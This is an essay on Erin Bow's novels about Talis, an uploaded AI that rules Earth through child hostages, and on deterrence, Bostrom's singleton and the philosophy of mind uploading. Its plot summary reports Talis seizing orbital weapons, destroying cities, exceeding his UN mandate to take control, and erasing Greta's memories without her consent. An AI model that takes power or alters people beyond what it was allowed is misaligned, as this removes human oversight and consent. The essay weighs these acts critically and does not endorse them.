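# Erin Bow's The Swan Riders: rule by an AI and a girl made into one

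## The story and the world it is set in

*The Swan Riders* is a young adult science fiction novel by the Canadian writer Erin Bow. It came out on 20 September 2016, according to its Goodreads page, and is the second of two books in the Prisoners of Peace series. The first, *The Scorpion Rules*, came out on 22 September 2015, according to its Simon & Schuster page. In both novels, an artificial intelligence named Talis rules the Earth and keeps its countries from fighting by holding their rulers' children hostage. Greta, the narrator, is one of those children in the first book and has become an AI in the second.

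Bow studied particle physics and worked at CERN, the laboratory near Geneva, before giving up science to write. She came to Canada from Nebraska in 1997, according to her introduction on the podcast Middle Grade Ninja, and has published poetry under her maiden name, Erin Noteboom. She works in a garden shed in Kitchener, Ontario, according to Wild Writers' page on her.

The hostage story grew out of an unfinished novel about the fall of the Aztec capital in 1521. In Publishers Weekly's *Q & A with Erin Bow*, Bow recalls writing some 30,000 words of it before a thief took her computer, backup and notebook from her hand luggage. She kept the figure that had interested her most, a sacrificial victim who is both royal and doomed, and moved it to the ruins of Saskatchewan. Talis was not in the first draft. Bow invented him when her early readers asked how anyone would get the nations of the world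 to cooperate. She thinks of him as the talking cat from her first novel, *Plain Kate*, with orbital weapons.

### How Talis came to rule

The novels take place about four hundred years from now. Long before the story begins, the polar ice caps melted and the sea covered large parts of the land. Whole populations moved, water and food ran short, and regional wars spread, followed by famine and disease. Tadiana Jones, in Fantasy Literature's review of *The Scorpion Rules by Erin Bow*, puts the loss at three quarters of the world's people.

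Robert Wiersema writes in his Quill and Quire review of *The Scorpion Rules* that the United Nations appointed Talis to stop the wars. In the prologue, which Fantasy Literature reprints, Talis first says that stopping the killing was his job, then corrects himself: "I sort of took it upon myself. Expanded my portfolio a bit." He seized the world's networked weapons, especially those in orbit, and blew up cities until governments obeyed him.

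Destroying cities worked for a while, but in a passage on Goodreads' page of quotes from *The Scorpion Rules*, Talis explains that it fails in the long run and that he needs to find a loss that the people in charge will not accept. His first rule for stopping wars is therefore "make it personal." Anyone who wants to rule a country must give Talis a child. These hostages, the Children of Peace, grow up in isolated enclaves called Preceptures, under the care of robots and AIs. If a hostage's country goes to war before she turns eighteen, she dies, whether her country attacked or was attacked. A hostage who reaches eighteen goes home, but she cannot take her throne until she has a child of her own to send in her place. Greta is a hostage of the seventh generation.

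A ruler can still declare war under this system, knowing exactly what the penalty will be. A state that refuses to follow the rules faces a heavier penalty, the loss of a city, according to a Cooperative Children's Book Center review reprinted in TeachingBooks' *Book Resume for The Scorpion Rules*.

The Swan Riders, who come for the hostages, are human and officially employed by the United Nations. They travel on horseback, wearing harnesses with wings of aluminum and glossy feathers. When a war begins, a Rider brings the declaration to the Precepture, announces that the children's lives are forfeit "by order of the United Nations, by the will of Talis," and walks the hostage to a place the children know only as the grey room, from which no hostage has ever returned.

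Some of the AIs in this world were once people. They are called Class Two AIs, and each began as a human mind uploaded from the brain into a machine. The Abbot who runs Greta's Precepture is a Class Two, with the full legal rights of a person. So is Talis, who was once a human named Michael. The robot proctors that guard the children are a lower sort of machine. Greta accepts that they may be intelligent but does not believe they are sentient.

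Bow worked out much more of this world than she had room to include. In the Publishers Weekly interview, she mentions a Free State of Boston that turned to piracy as the sea rose, a colony that harvests floating plastic from the Pacific, and St. Paul under robot occupation, which she calls her revenge for graduate school.

### *The Scorpion Rules*

Greta Gustafsen Stuart is sixteen, Duchess of Halifax and Crown Princess of the Pan Polar Confederacy, which is roughly Canada. She has spent over a decade at Precepture Four, a refitted monastery in Saskatchewan, where the hostages keep goats, grow vegetables and read the Stoics. They also memorise the Utterances, a kind of scripture that collects the sayings of Talis, many of them jokes. Greta has accepted that she may have to die and intends to do it with dignity. Her country controls the Great Lakes, and its neighbours to the south are short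 of water.

The first chapter, which Simon & Schuster have put online, shows the system at work. Seven hostages are in a history lesson on the assassination of Archduke Franz Ferdinand when one of them sees dust on the horizon, which means a Rider is coming. Greta and the boy beside her, Sidney Carlow, both expect to die, since her country and his are close to war over water. While they wait, Sidney argues that the First World War could never happen now, and asks whether the Tsar would have gone to war for an ally if someone had been holding his children. Then the Abbot tells them that Sidney's country, the Mississippi Delta Confederacy, has declared war on Tennessee and Kentucky rather than on Greta's country. Sidney's father governs the Confederacy and must have made the decision himself, knowing it would mean his son's death. "But he's my dad," Sidney says. Greta, sick with relief, takes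 his wrist and offers to walk with him, but he goes out alone with the Rider.

That war produces a new state, the Cumberland Alliance, with its capital in Indianapolis. Its leader, General Wilma Armenteros, must now supply a hostage, and her grandson Elián Palnik arrives at the Precepture angry and in chains. He wasn't raised to accept being a hostage. He introduces himself as Spartacus, there to lead a slave revolt, and the machines give him electric shocks. When he keeps resisting, they punish the other children along with him. Greta, who has never thought about escape, begins to see what the Precepture has been doing to all of them. She stands up for Elián, and the machines punish her too. She also realizes that she is in love with her roommate, Princess Da-Xia, or Xie.

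In SuperSummary's plot summary of *The Scorpion Rules*, Cumberland wants the Great Lakes and declares war on the Pan Polar Confederacy, which ought to mean death for both Elián and Greta. General Armenteros tries to get around the rule by invading the Precepture. She means to rescue her grandson and, according to Aippersbach's (2016) review of the novel, to use Greta as leverage for the water. Her interrogator, Tolliver Burr, crushes Greta's hands in an apple press while Greta's mother, the queen, watches over a video link.

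Talis then arrives in the borrowed body of a young woman, one of his Riders. He attacks the Cumberland soldiers and stops the torture. Elián's life is still forfeit for what his grandmother has done, and Greta looks for a way to save him. The Abbot has already told her that the grey room has two doors, one leading to death and the other to the upload, which many people do not survive and nobody survives unwillingly. She offers Talis her human life in exchange for Elián's safety. Talis is lonely because most of the other AIs are gone, and he agrees. Greta spends her last night as a human with Xie, then goes through the procedure and becomes the first new AI in more than a century.

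### *The Swan Riders*

The second novel opens where the first one stops. Talis wants to take Greta home to his headquarters in the Red Mountains. They travel on horseback with two Swan Riders as escort, crossing eight hundred miles of Saskatchewan, according to the publisher's description on Fable. One of the Utterances suggests a reason to avoid flying: an enemy can shoot down a shuttle, and "you won't always know who to blow up afterwards."

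As an AI, Greta can tap into satellites and sees differently. New transmitters have turned her fingertips silver, and her own memories are now a small part of all she has stored. But the hardware is destroying her body. Talis uses Swan Riders' bodies himself, and his remedy is for Greta to move into one when hers fails.

The Riders have sworn to give the AIs their loyalty and the use of their bodies. Simon Teen's page for *The Swan Riders* describes them as "part army, part cult." Talis is using the body of a Rider named Rachel. Her partner, Francis Xavier, is also a Rider, and he has to watch an AI walk around in the body of the woman he loves. According to Literary Treats' 2016 review, much of the book's heart is in these three characters rather than in Greta.

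Greta's memory is a more urgent problem than her body. An AI in these novels has perfect recall, so it relives its experiences at full strength when it remembers them, and Greta's recent experiences include the apple press. A new AI can get caught in a loop of reliving memories and die, a collapse the characters call "skinning." Chapters from Talis's past, placed between stages of the journey, show him trying to keep the earliest AIs sane and losing most of them. He does not intend to lose Greta, so he keeps her attention on small things in front of her. When the memories start to overwhelm her anyway, he goes into her mind and cuts some of them out.

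He means it kindly, and it keeps her alive, but Greta had wanted to keep those memories despite the danger. "He took it, and I didn't say he could," she says afterwards. For a stretch of the book she is calm, observant and cold. Elián, who has returned to the story, notices the change at once. After she stands by while someone gets hurt, he tells her that the old Greta would have stepped in. She answers that she was outnumbered, and he says that wouldn't have stopped her before.

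The Pan Polar Confederacy is in open revolt against Talis over what happened to its princess, Greta. Some of the insurgents in the grassland hope to rescue her, while others would rather see her dead than have her as an AI. Elián has no affection for Talis either. When Elián challenges him, Talis retorts that Elián has no idea what he has seen and "no right to judge." Horses, Talis adds, do not use hunger as a weapon or pump nerve gas into each other's preschools. He thinks of his rule as the alternative to such atrocities and has stopped looking for another.

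The escort is less safe than it looks, because not every Rider is as loyal as the oath requires. Talis, the ruler of the world, is also vulnerable because he is travelling in an ordinary human body, and Kirkus Reviews describes him as open to both physical and emotional attack. Steven McEvoy's Goodreads review lists among the book's subjects what it would be like for an AI connected to the whole world to lose that connection, which fits what the journey does to Talis. Around this point, reviewers start calling him Michael, his name when he was a man. He has to ask how much of that man is left, while Greta is working out how much is left of her. Rachel's fate depends on his because they share a body.

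Greta begins to recover what she lost. Bow shows this in the narration, which is slow and crowded with detail while Greta is most machine-like, then speeds up and changes in tone as her feeling for other people returns.

Late in the book a second Talis appears, a copy that goes by "Two." He and Michael were once the same AI and differ only in what has happened to each since. Michael has been through the journey in Rachel's body, while Two is still the Talis who has ruled for centuries. The two come into conflict. Talis also dies in the story, but the existence of two versions complicates his death, and at least one reader on Goodreads finished the novel unsure what to make of it.

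By now uprisings against Talis are multiplying and the old threats no longer end them. His instinct is to take the harshest course, because it is the only one he can see. Greta insists that there must be a better way to keep the peace than the one she grew up under. She had found a third possibility before, in the grey room, when the choice seemed to be between Elián's death and disobedience. Bow does not bring Greta home to Xie, who is mentioned but never appears, and leaves the planet's future unsettled. The Goodreads reviewer Kogiopsis calls the ending messy and quotes Greta as saying that it may not be the start of a happy story, but "one way or another, it was a new beginning."

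## Peace kept by hostages: how Talis rules

Rulers who start a war usually risk other people's children and may win a lake or a river. Talis holds a child of every ruler hostage, so a ruler who decides on war also puts their own child at risk. According to Emilie Coulter's Shelf Awareness review of the first novel, he reasons that world leaders need "a little skin in the game."

The case for ruling this way needs four things to be true:

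1. Rulers value their children more than anything they could gain from a war.
2. They believe that Talis will kill the child.
3. Nobody can free the hostages or overthrow Talis.
4. The lives that peace saves justify killing children when a war happens anyway.

Bow never sets the argument out like this, but over the two novels something goes wrong at every one of these points.

### What a child is worth to a ruler

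Suppose a ruler values a war at 30 and her child's life at 100. If she is certain that Talis will carry out the execution, war leaves her 70 worse off and she keeps the peace. If she thinks there is only a one in five chance of it, her expected loss is 20, the war still looks worth 10 to her, and she attacks. She breaks even when the chance of execution times 100 equals 30, so the threat deters her only if she thinks execution is more than 30% likely. In general, the threat works when

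p > G / C

where p is the chance of execution as the ruler sees it, G is what she would gain from war and C is what the child's life is worth to her. If G is larger than C, the fraction is above 1, and no threat to the child will stop her, however sure she is that Talis means it.

Sidney's father, who chose war knowing the penalty, seems to be in that position. A ruler can be in it without being cruel, because G includes what she hopes to save as well as what she hopes to win. In a world short of water, a ruler who cares deeply about her people might decide that their survival matters more than her own child. Hostages are therefore less likely to restrain her than a selfish ruler who loves his child.

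The system also affects who rules. Someone who can't bear to hand over a child can turn down the job, which leaves it to people who mind less. But hereditary rulers like Greta's mother were once hostages themselves and know what they are sending a child into. It's hard to say which effect would be stronger.

*The Scorpion Rules, Erin Bow* (2015), a review on the blog Reading the End, notes that Talis also kills the attacked ruler's child, with no exceptions. This spares him from judging who started a war and gives both sides a reason to settle early. But it also weakens the deterrent for a ruler who expects an attack, because her child will probably die either way. Suppose she values her child's life at 100 and thinks her neighbor is 80% likely to invade whatever she does. Striking first adds only 20 to her expected loss, so she does it if the benefit to her is 30.

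The same rule also helps bullies. A ruler known to care little about her own child can threaten war to get water from a neighbor who cares very much about theirs. If the neighbor gives in, Talis would count the result as peace.

### Whether Talis will go through with it

Killing a hostage after a war has started does nothing to stop the war, so whoever holds her will be tempted to spare her. A ruler who expects this will not take the threat very seriously.

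Kosto (2012), in *Hostages in the Middle Ages*, describes medieval hostages as given rather than taken, to guarantee treaties, wartime promises and even financial deals. In principle, the threat to the hostage's life secured the agreement, but keepers rarely executed hostages even though people often broke their agreements. Strange History's blog post *Hostage Taking in Ancient and Medieval Times* (2012) reports that Kosto found only about thirty cases of killing.

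By the arithmetic above, such hostages should have been nearly useless as a deterrent. If a keeper kills after one broken promise in twenty, a hostage worth 100 deters only those who would gain less than 5 by breaking a promise. Yet rulers still gave and accepted hostages for centuries, so the hostages must have served some other purpose.

In *The State of Play*, Bennett and Weikert (2016) suggest that medieval hostageship was often a long-term social contract that overlapped with fostering, wardship and arranged marriage. Rulers also put hostages on display. Under the Treaty of Norham in 1209, William I of Scotland handed over his daughters Margaret and Isabella to King John of England, who presented them at his court as proof of his power over the Scottish king. Ryan Lavelle, a historian in their collection, thinks early medieval hostages had more to fear from losing status and honor than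 from physical attack. Still, Cnut disfigured the hostages of his father, Swein, and their faces reminded everyone what could follow a broken oath.

Hostages could also learn to get along with the people who held them. Strange History describes young hostages growing up in a foreign culture and, ideally, going home as a bridge between two peoples. The Preceptures could work the same way, since Greta's classmates come from all over the world and many will go home to rule. Jana Nyman, in a second review on Fantasy Literature's page, thinks the mixture is deliberate because Talis needs the children to understand that their actions affect more than their own families. A queen may find it harder to invade a neighboring king if she once herded goats with him. That kind of peace would not depend on killing anyone, but it takes a generation to arrive, and it did not save Sidney.

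Talis relies on certainty instead. He kills the hostages every time, so p stays close to 1. Sidney's death can't call back his father's army, but it is meant to prevent the next war by showing every other ruler what to expect.

It also makes Greta's bargain at the end of the first novel risky for Talis. A ruler who hears that he spared Elián could reasonably conclude that Talis's death sentences are negotiable.

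### Hostages on one side only

In *Reciprocal measures for arms stabilization*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1960) wrote that two Cold War nuclear forces able to retaliate against each other are in some ways like an exchange of hostages, because each country's civilians live within reach of the other's missiles. He concluded that weapons able to hurt civilians but unable to destroy the enemy's strategic forces can make the world safer, because they give neither side much reason to strike first.

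Talis holds hostages but gives none. No country can retaliate by killing someone he loves, so he loses little by carrying out a threat, and that makes the threat easier to believe. But an exchange of hostages would protect both sides. Talis promises to send the children home at eighteen, and the rulers have only his word because they hold nothing of his as security. He comes closest to risking something of his own in *The Swan Riders*, when he travels in a human body.

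Threats seem to work badly between equals, at least among AI models. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises. When a player used nuclear weapons, its opponent de-escalated on the next turn in 4 of 28 cases, or 14%. (This count is from the appendix; the main text gives 18% for the same level of force.) Threats of the form "if you do this, I will do that" did somewhat better, with 77 of 285 followed by de-escalation. The few successes came mostly from players that had already shown they would act, which lends some support to Talis's habit of never letting a war go unpunished. But Payne's players were rivals of comparable strength and usually answered a nuclear strike by hitting back harder, which Talis's subjects can't do. Payne also warns that 21 games are too few for firm statistics.

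Newer results make this less clear. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) ran a border crisis between two nuclear powers. The AI players kept finding ways out of it, even after one side received extra tactical weapons. When League and Dawson told that side to resolve the dispute on its own terms, the players started using nuclear weapons. They ran only a few games of each version, and their setup differed from Payne's in more than one way, so they don't claim to know the cause. If the objective was the cause, hostages would be least effective at restraining a government with a definite aim, such as Cumberland, which wants the Great Lakes.

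In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) asked eight models what a state should do in each of 76 escalation scenarios. Every model recommended using nuclear weapons in under 2% of its answers, but they recommended threatening to use them in between 8% and 22%, depending on the model. When the researchers asked the same question five times, all five answers agreed for only 43% of the prompts. The models gave one-off advice with no opponent to respond, so the benchmark measures how often they recommend threats but doesn't test whether those threats would work.

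### Rescue and revolt

The hostage system depends on rulers loving their children, but the rulers who do also have the most reason to attack Talis. General Armenteros is the obvious example, since she cares enough about her grandson Elián to send soldiers to the Precepture for him. If they had got him away safely, her p would have dropped to zero.

In the publisher's description on NetGalley, Elián's country, Cumberland, invades and takes "the hostages hostage." Greta is as valuable to Cumberland as she is to Talis, because her mother will make concessions to whoever holds her to keep her alive. Talis has made the building worth attacking by keeping the heirs of several countries there. He retakes it by force, so his hostage system itself depends on the older and cruder threat of his weapons.

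The revolt in *The Swan Riders* is harder for Talis to deal with. The Pan Polar Confederacy rises up because of what happened to Greta, who can no longer serve as its hostage. A hostage restrains people only while they still hope to get her back, and Greta's mother has already lost her. In terms of the formula, C has fallen to zero, at least as far as Greta is concerned, so any gain from fighting is now enough.

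Many of the people fighting Talis are not rulers. The insurgents on the grassland have no children in a Precepture, so he has nothing personal to threaten them with. He can still destroy cities, but he already knows that this doesn't work for long. He also needs people to bring the hostages to the grey room, and by this point he can't trust all of his Riders. However determined he is, p, the chance that he carries out the threat, can be no higher than the chance that a Rider obeys him.

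### One power at the top

Talis has made the kind of world that the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a singleton. In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) defines this as a world order with "a single decision-making agency at the highest level." It can prevent any threat to its own existence and supremacy, and it can control the major features of its domain, including taxes and territory. A singleton could be a democratic world republic, a dictatorship, a friendly superintelligent machine, or a "transcending upload" that comes to dominate the world. A transcending upload is a biological mind copied into a computer and enhanced until it is superintelligent.

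Talis, himself an upload, comes very close to this last example, but he uses his power narrowly. He leaves countries to run themselves and quarrel over water, and he lets a war create the Cumberland Alliance. Bostrom allows for this too, since a singleton might do no more than guarantee security in the background.

The main argument for a singleton is that it can solve coordination problems that separate powers may never solve. The clearest case is an arms race, in which each country arms because the others do, though all of them would be better off if they stopped together. Bostrom also mentions a race to colonize space that uses up its resources, and extreme inequality if one state uses a large lead in technology to harm everyone else. He thinks it more likely than not that life from Earth will eventually form a singleton, and he suggests that a terrible war could speed this up, as the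 two world wars led to the League of Nations and the United Nations. Bow's history goes much the same way, except that Talis solves only part of the problem. He punishes countries for fighting over water but does little about the shortage that makes them fight.

But a bad singleton ruins the whole civilization. When one country among many has a bad government, its people can leave, its neighbors may intervene, and better-run countries can show what else is possible. Under a bad singleton none of this can happen, and good enough surveillance could make its rule permanent. In Talis's world, no country keeps the peace without hostages, so nobody can move to one, and Greta has no existing example to point to when she argues with him for a better way in *The Swan Riders*.

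The second Talis, who appears late in that book, makes it unclear whether the world still has a singleton. On Bostrom's definition, many separate agents can count as one agency if they share the same values and goals, so two copies of Talis who agreed about everything would qualify. Once Michael and Two come into conflict, there are two powers at the top, and holding hostages cannot prevent war between them.

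### Whether he has the right

Judged only by the number of lives saved, Talis has a very strong case. Suppose that an average war would kill 10,000 people and that two hostages also die for each war he fails to prevent. He would save more lives than he took even if his threats prevented only one war in 5,000. These numbers are invented, but realistic ones would not change the result much. Kirkus Reviews concedes that he "may not be a bad supreme ruler," and Reading the End credits Bow with showing the benefits of the hostage system while calling Talis "kind of a psychopath."

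The count leaves out the cities Talis has destroyed and the childhoods the surviving hostages spend watching the horizon for dust. It also compares his rule with the wars of four centuries ago, but the fair comparison is with the next best way of keeping the peace. If some other arrangement would prevent nearly as many wars without executing anyone, the argument for holding hostages is much weaker.

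Aippersbach writes that the children held hostage for this peace never chose to be sacrifices. Talis could reply that civilians in a bombed city didn't choose to die either, and that there are far more of them. That is true, but Sidney has threatened nobody and has no power over his father, and Talis has him killed on purpose to influence other people. Someone who judges actions only by their results can accept this if the results are good enough, but someone who thinks it wrong to use a person in this way will reject it however many wars it prevents.

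Even a ruler who does more good than harm may have no right to rule. Chung and Schiff (2025), in *AI and the Social Contract*, compare governments' current use of AI with five theories of why people should obey a state, from Thomas Hobbes's to Robert Nozick's. They find that this use falls short on accountability, participation, protection of rights, fairness and freedom from coercion, and Talis would do badly on all five.

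They also distinguish three kinds of consent, which helps show where Talis's claim is weakest. Explicit consent is what people actually agree to. The United Nations agreed to have Talis stop the wars, which is less than agreeing to have him rule. Tacit consent, which people give by living under a government without resisting, means little when resistance can get a city destroyed. Hypothetical consent is what reasonable people would agree to if asked, and here Talis has more of a case. Hobbes thought that people would accept a very powerful ruler to escape constant war, and the survivors of the wars before Talis might well have accepted him. John Rawls asked what rules people would choose if they didn't know what position in society they would have. Under that test, a person who might turn out to be Greta would want to keep looking for something better than Talis's rule.

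Critics of rule by algorithms, or "algocracy," often object that people cannot see how the algorithms reach their decisions. The philosopher John Danaher has made a well-known version of this argument. Volkov (2025), in *The root of algocratic illegitimacy*, replies that secrecy makes a government illegitimate only because it leads to violations of the public's rights and of the government's duties to the public. Algorithms do not seem to have such duties, so standards made for human rulers do not apply to them with quite the same force. Volkov concludes only that opponents of algocracy need new arguments, not that algorithms may rule.

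Neither side of that debate fits Talis very well. Secrecy is hardly his main fault, since every ruler knows what he will do and when. He is also a poor candidate for Volkov's exemption, because he was born human, has the legal rights of a person, and gets lonely. If he can make promises and break them, people can hold him to the standards they apply to any other dictator.

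## Greta's change into an AI and the question of who she is afterwards

People can hold Talis to human standards partly because he used to be a man named Michael. That assumes he is still Michael in some sense, and in *The Swan Riders* Greta faces the same question about who she is as soon as she becomes an AI.

After the upload, she still remembers being Greta, but she has lost the human ability to let a bad memory fade, which puts her in danger of skinning. Talis's remedies, cutting out memories and moving her into a Rider's body, would change her further.

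In *Mind Uploading*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2014) describes several ways of getting a mind into a computer. In destructive uploading, technicians might freeze a brain, record its neurons and their connections layer by layer, and load the results into a computer model. In gradual uploading, tiny devices would attach to single neurons, learn to do what each neuron does and take its place, until no biological neurons remained. Nondestructive uploading would record the brain with a very fine scanner and leave it alive.

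Greta's upload is closest to the destructive kind, because her mind moves all at once and no separate human Greta leaves the grey room with the AI. But in Bow's version, the new mind keeps living in the old body for a while.

### Whether the AI is conscious

Chalmers divides the question "will I survive?" into whether the upload will be conscious, meaning that there is something it is like to be that upload, and whether it will be the same person who was uploaded.

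Behavior can show that a system is intelligent without showing that it feels anything. Greta thinks of the proctors at the Precepture this way. Biological theorists believe that only living things can be conscious. Functionalists believe that consciousness depends on how a system's parts work together, so silicon could support it as well as neurons do.

Chalmers leans towards functionalism and argues for it by imagining a gradual upload. Each new part does exactly what the old neuron did, so the person behaves and speaks the same way throughout. If consciousness is gone by the end, it either vanished at one step or faded along the way. The first would mean that replacing one tiny component ended consciousness entirely, and the second that someone could, say, see only in black and white while still insisting that nothing had changed. Chalmers finds both so hard to believe that he thinks consciousness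 would stay, though he admits that losing it without any outward sign is logically possible.

His argument covers a perfect functional duplicate, and Greta isn't quite one because she has new senses and perfect recall. Still, it's hard to see why remembering more would stop her from feeling. Bow also has her narrate the book, so readers take her experience for granted. A machine that felt nothing could produce the same sentences, but then nobody would suffer when Greta relived the apple press. Skinning would be only a software fault, Talis would be doing routine maintenance, and the story would make little sense.

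### A second Greta

Even if the AI is conscious, it might not be Greta. The right organization may be enough for consciousness, but it isn't enough to make two people the same person. Chalmers imagines a twin who matches him molecule for molecule and so has the same kind of experiences. If someone killed Chalmers, he would be dead even though the twin survived.

Now suppose that the grey room had left the human Greta alive. She would have gone back to Xie, and the AI would have ridden off with Talis. Most people would say that the girl with Xie was Greta and that the AI was a copy. Chalmers tells the story about himself, with survivors called BioDave and DigiDave, and turns it into an argument. In Greta's case it goes like this:

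1. If the human Greta is still alive, the AI is not Greta.
2. If the AI is not Greta while the human lives, killing the human does not turn it into her.
3. So the AI that comes out of the grey room is not Greta.

On one view, a person continues as whoever is most closely connected to them. The AI would then be Greta because no better candidate is left. But this makes her survival depend on whether some other body is still alive, which many people find hard to accept.

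Chalmers thinks the best reply is to treat the case as fission, the splitting of one person into two. Derek Parfit discussed a brain whose halves go into separate bodies and both keep working. The two people who wake up can't both be identical to the original, because they aren't identical to each other, yet it would be odd to call the operation fatal. *The Personal Identity Dilemma for Transhumanism* (Weir, 2024) quotes Parfit's question: "how can a double success be a failure?" Parfit answered that this kind of survival matters and strict identity doesn't. On that view Greta would have survived twice, though it would be unclear which survivor was heir to the Pan Polar throne.

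In the novel, Talis rather than Greta undergoes fission, becoming Michael and Two. Two's name marks him as the copy, but his life has changed less than Michael's. Weir describes a similar case in which one person's psychology is uploaded to two computers. Parfit favored an account of identity as psychological continuity that doesn't branch, so neither upload would be the original person, although either one alone would have been. On this account, Talis, the ruler of the world, stopped existing as soon as there were two of him.

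*Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis* (2025), a survey of people who work on preserving the dying for later revival, describes a disagreement among supporters of brain emulation about what it would mean to end one copy. Some think that each copy becomes a separate person at once, so ending it is death. Others think that identity lies mainly in memories, and that deleting a copy may be acceptable if its memories persist elsewhere. If Michael died and Two carried on, the only memories lost would be those from after the split, but these memories of living in Rachel's body are what make Michael different from Two.

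The same puzzle comes up with language models, since many copies of one model can run on different servers at once. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) considers the view that all copies with the same persona, or stable character, are a single mind. One difficulty is that copies running at the same time can hold contradictory beliefs. On this view, Michael and Two would be one mind as long as they kept the same character, but they no longer do by the time they meet.

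### Replacing a brain bit by bit

Chalmers also gives an argument that a person survives uploading. He imagines replacing 1% of Dave's brain each month with a silicon circuit that does the same job. It's hard to deny that he is still Dave after the first month, and after 100 months his brain is entirely silicon. If he survives each replacement, he survives the whole process. Anyone who disagrees has to name the month in which he died or, with smaller steps, the single neuron whose replacement killed him. Chalmers then speeds the process up from years to hours to seconds, and asks why going from seconds to an instant should make a difference. If it doesn't, Dave survives destructive uploading, and presumably Greta does too.

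Weir thinks he could survive having 1% of his brain replaced with a Lego brick, but it doesn't follow that he could survive having all of it replaced with Lego. Chalmers could answer that Dave survives because the circuits, unlike Lego, keep his brain working. But that assumes that whatever preserves the brain's function preserves the person, which is what Chalmers set out to prove. Chalmers also relies on Dave's unbroken stream of consciousness. Weir, following Joseph Corabi and Susan Schneider, replies that the stream could continue unbroken and still belong to someone new by the end.

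Chalmers thinks the best reply is that the intermediate steps matter. A ship whose planks are replaced one at a time is plausibly still the same ship, while a duplicate built from scratch is a new one. In *Selective Optimism about Mind-Uploading*, Weber explains the difference by immanent causation, the way a lasting object causes its own later states. A new part needs time to settle in before it counts as part of the object doing the causing.

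In Weber's toy model, an object has 100 parts, and a new part takes three units of time to become an old one. If r parts change in each unit of time, about 3r of them are new at any moment once the process is under way. At modest speeds, the old parts' share of the causing is therefore

(100 − 3r)%

The share is 97% when one part changes per unit of time, 85% when five change and 70% when ten change. If all 100 parts change at once, the share is zero because no old parts are left to absorb the new ones.

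Weber concludes that a person could survive having their brain gradually replaced, but not being scanned and copied, if survival requires that the brain continue or slowly turn into other hardware. He grants that philosophers dispute this. If he is right, Greta probably died in the grey room and the AI only has her memories. Chalmers is more hopeful, but even he would hesitate to undergo destructive uploading.

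### Books, paintings and faxes

Goldwater (2021), in *Uploads, Faxes, and You*, denies that gradual replacement is uploading. Uploading means sending information somewhere else, as a fax machine does. Replacing the parts of a page one by one may preserve the page, but it doesn't send a fax. Weber calls this a dispute about a word, which is partly true. But Chalmers's argument requires that replacing a brain in place be the same kind of process as sending its contents elsewhere, and replacing the brain faster doesn't send its contents anywhere.

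Goldwater's main claim is that a mind could survive uploading only if it were an abstract object, like a novel, rather than a particular thing, like a painting. A novel still exists after its manuscript burns if there is a copy, but a painting is lost when its canvas burns, however good the photographs of it are.

If Greta is like a novel, which can have many copies, then the AI is Greta, but every other copy of her is equally Greta. Goldwater leaves open whether minds are like this. Weir finds the idea counterintuitive, because two copies soon differ from each other and one person can't differ from herself. Parfit doubted that anyone could love an abstract type as they love a person. Goldwater answers that people love books and symphonies, though Xie might reasonably want more than that kind of love.

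Although Talis has a copy of himself, he treats Greta as if no copy could replace her. He works hard to keep her from skinning.

### Her memories and her feelings

Suppose that Greta did survive the upload. Talis then starts cutting into her mind, and the question comes up again.

According to the memory theory associated with John Locke, you are the same person as whoever had the experiences you remember. By this standard, the upload preserved Greta very well, because her perfect recall gives her a firmer hold on her human past than most adults have on their childhoods, but the cuts are harder to judge.

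Lecture slides on uploading from the University of Notre Dame use the eighteenth-century philosopher Thomas Reid's objection to the memory theory of personal identity. A young officer who captures an enemy's standard remembers being flogged at school. Later, as a general, he remembers capturing the standard but has forgotten the flogging. The theory implies that the general is the officer and the officer is the boy, but that the general is not the boy, which is impossible.

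Parfit's version of the psychological theory avoids this problem by allowing identity to hold through a chain of connections, so the general is the same person as the boy because each stage of his life connects to the next. Greta passes this test too, as long as she remembers enough of what came just before each cut. But if being Greta requires nothing more, it's hard to explain why Elián is so alarmed.

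Elián is reacting to the way she stands by while someone gets hurt. Her concern for other people seems to have depended on the memories Talis removed. *Where is the Mind?* contains nearly the opposite case, a fictional upload named Chanda who works in a simulated office. His memory is erased at the end of every day, but he keeps the same skills, temperament and values. A friend would still recognize Chanda each morning, even though he wouldn't know the friend, whereas Elián hardly recognizes Greta, who knows who he is.

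On Parfit's view, there may be no definite answer to whether the cold Greta is the old one, because the connections between them hold to some degree and any cutoff is partly arbitrary. That fits the middle of the novel rather well. But her recovery would be strange if the old Greta had ceased to exist. Weber says that a crumbled Michelangelo statue, rebuilt from the same matter exactly as before, would be a replica. Greta's recovery is more like getting over an injury, because her feeling for others returns to a mind that never stopped thinking.

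Asking Greta whether she is still the same person wouldn't settle the question. In *Should You Upload Your Mind?*, Gäb (2023) expects that his upload would remember his past and insist on being him, but the upload might be wrong. He wants to preserve a "minimal self," the bare fact that certain experiences are his, and nobody has a theory of what that depends on. He concludes that a dying person should probably upload anyway, because they have nothing to lose.

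Greta had little to lose either, since Cumberland's war had already put her life in Talis's hands. She also avoids a contradiction that Weir finds in most enthusiasm for uploading. Enthusiasts believe uploading works because they think identity is nothing more than a pattern, but they want to upload because they care deeply about their own survival. Following Parfit, Weir thinks this concern makes sense only if identity is something over and above a person's psychology and physical makeup. Greta uploads for Elián's sake, so her bargain succeeds if he lives, whether or not the person who wakes up in the grey room is still her.

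Talis has access to the mind of the AI that Greta becomes. *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis* mentions the worry that an upload might run on an operating system controlled by someone who doesn't have its best interests in mind, and notes that this is more troubling for people who think the upload would really be them. Talis wants to help Greta, but he edits her without asking. Whether the AI is Greta or someone new, he has taken her memories.

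### Living in someone else's body

Goldwater recalls Locke's story of a prince whose soul enters a cobbler's body, bringing the prince's memories with it. Locke's followers say that the person goes where the memories go. Talis in Rachel's body is much the same case, except that Rachel has a partner who has to ride with Talis and watch.

Biological theorists say that people are living organisms, which would make the woman on the horse Rachel with an AI's thoughts in her head. If people instead go where their psychology goes, the rider is Talis, and it's unclear what has become of Rachel. Francis Xavier seems to need something from both theories, because he knows that Talis is talking but it still matters to him that the body is Rachel's.

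Philosophers are similarly divided. Chalmers cites a 2009 survey of 931 philosophers, in which 34% favored a psychological view of identity and 17% a biological one. The survey also asked about a teletransporter that destroys a traveler's body and builds an exact duplicate out of new matter. Of those with a psychological view, 67% thought the traveler survives, compared with 12% of those with a biological view.

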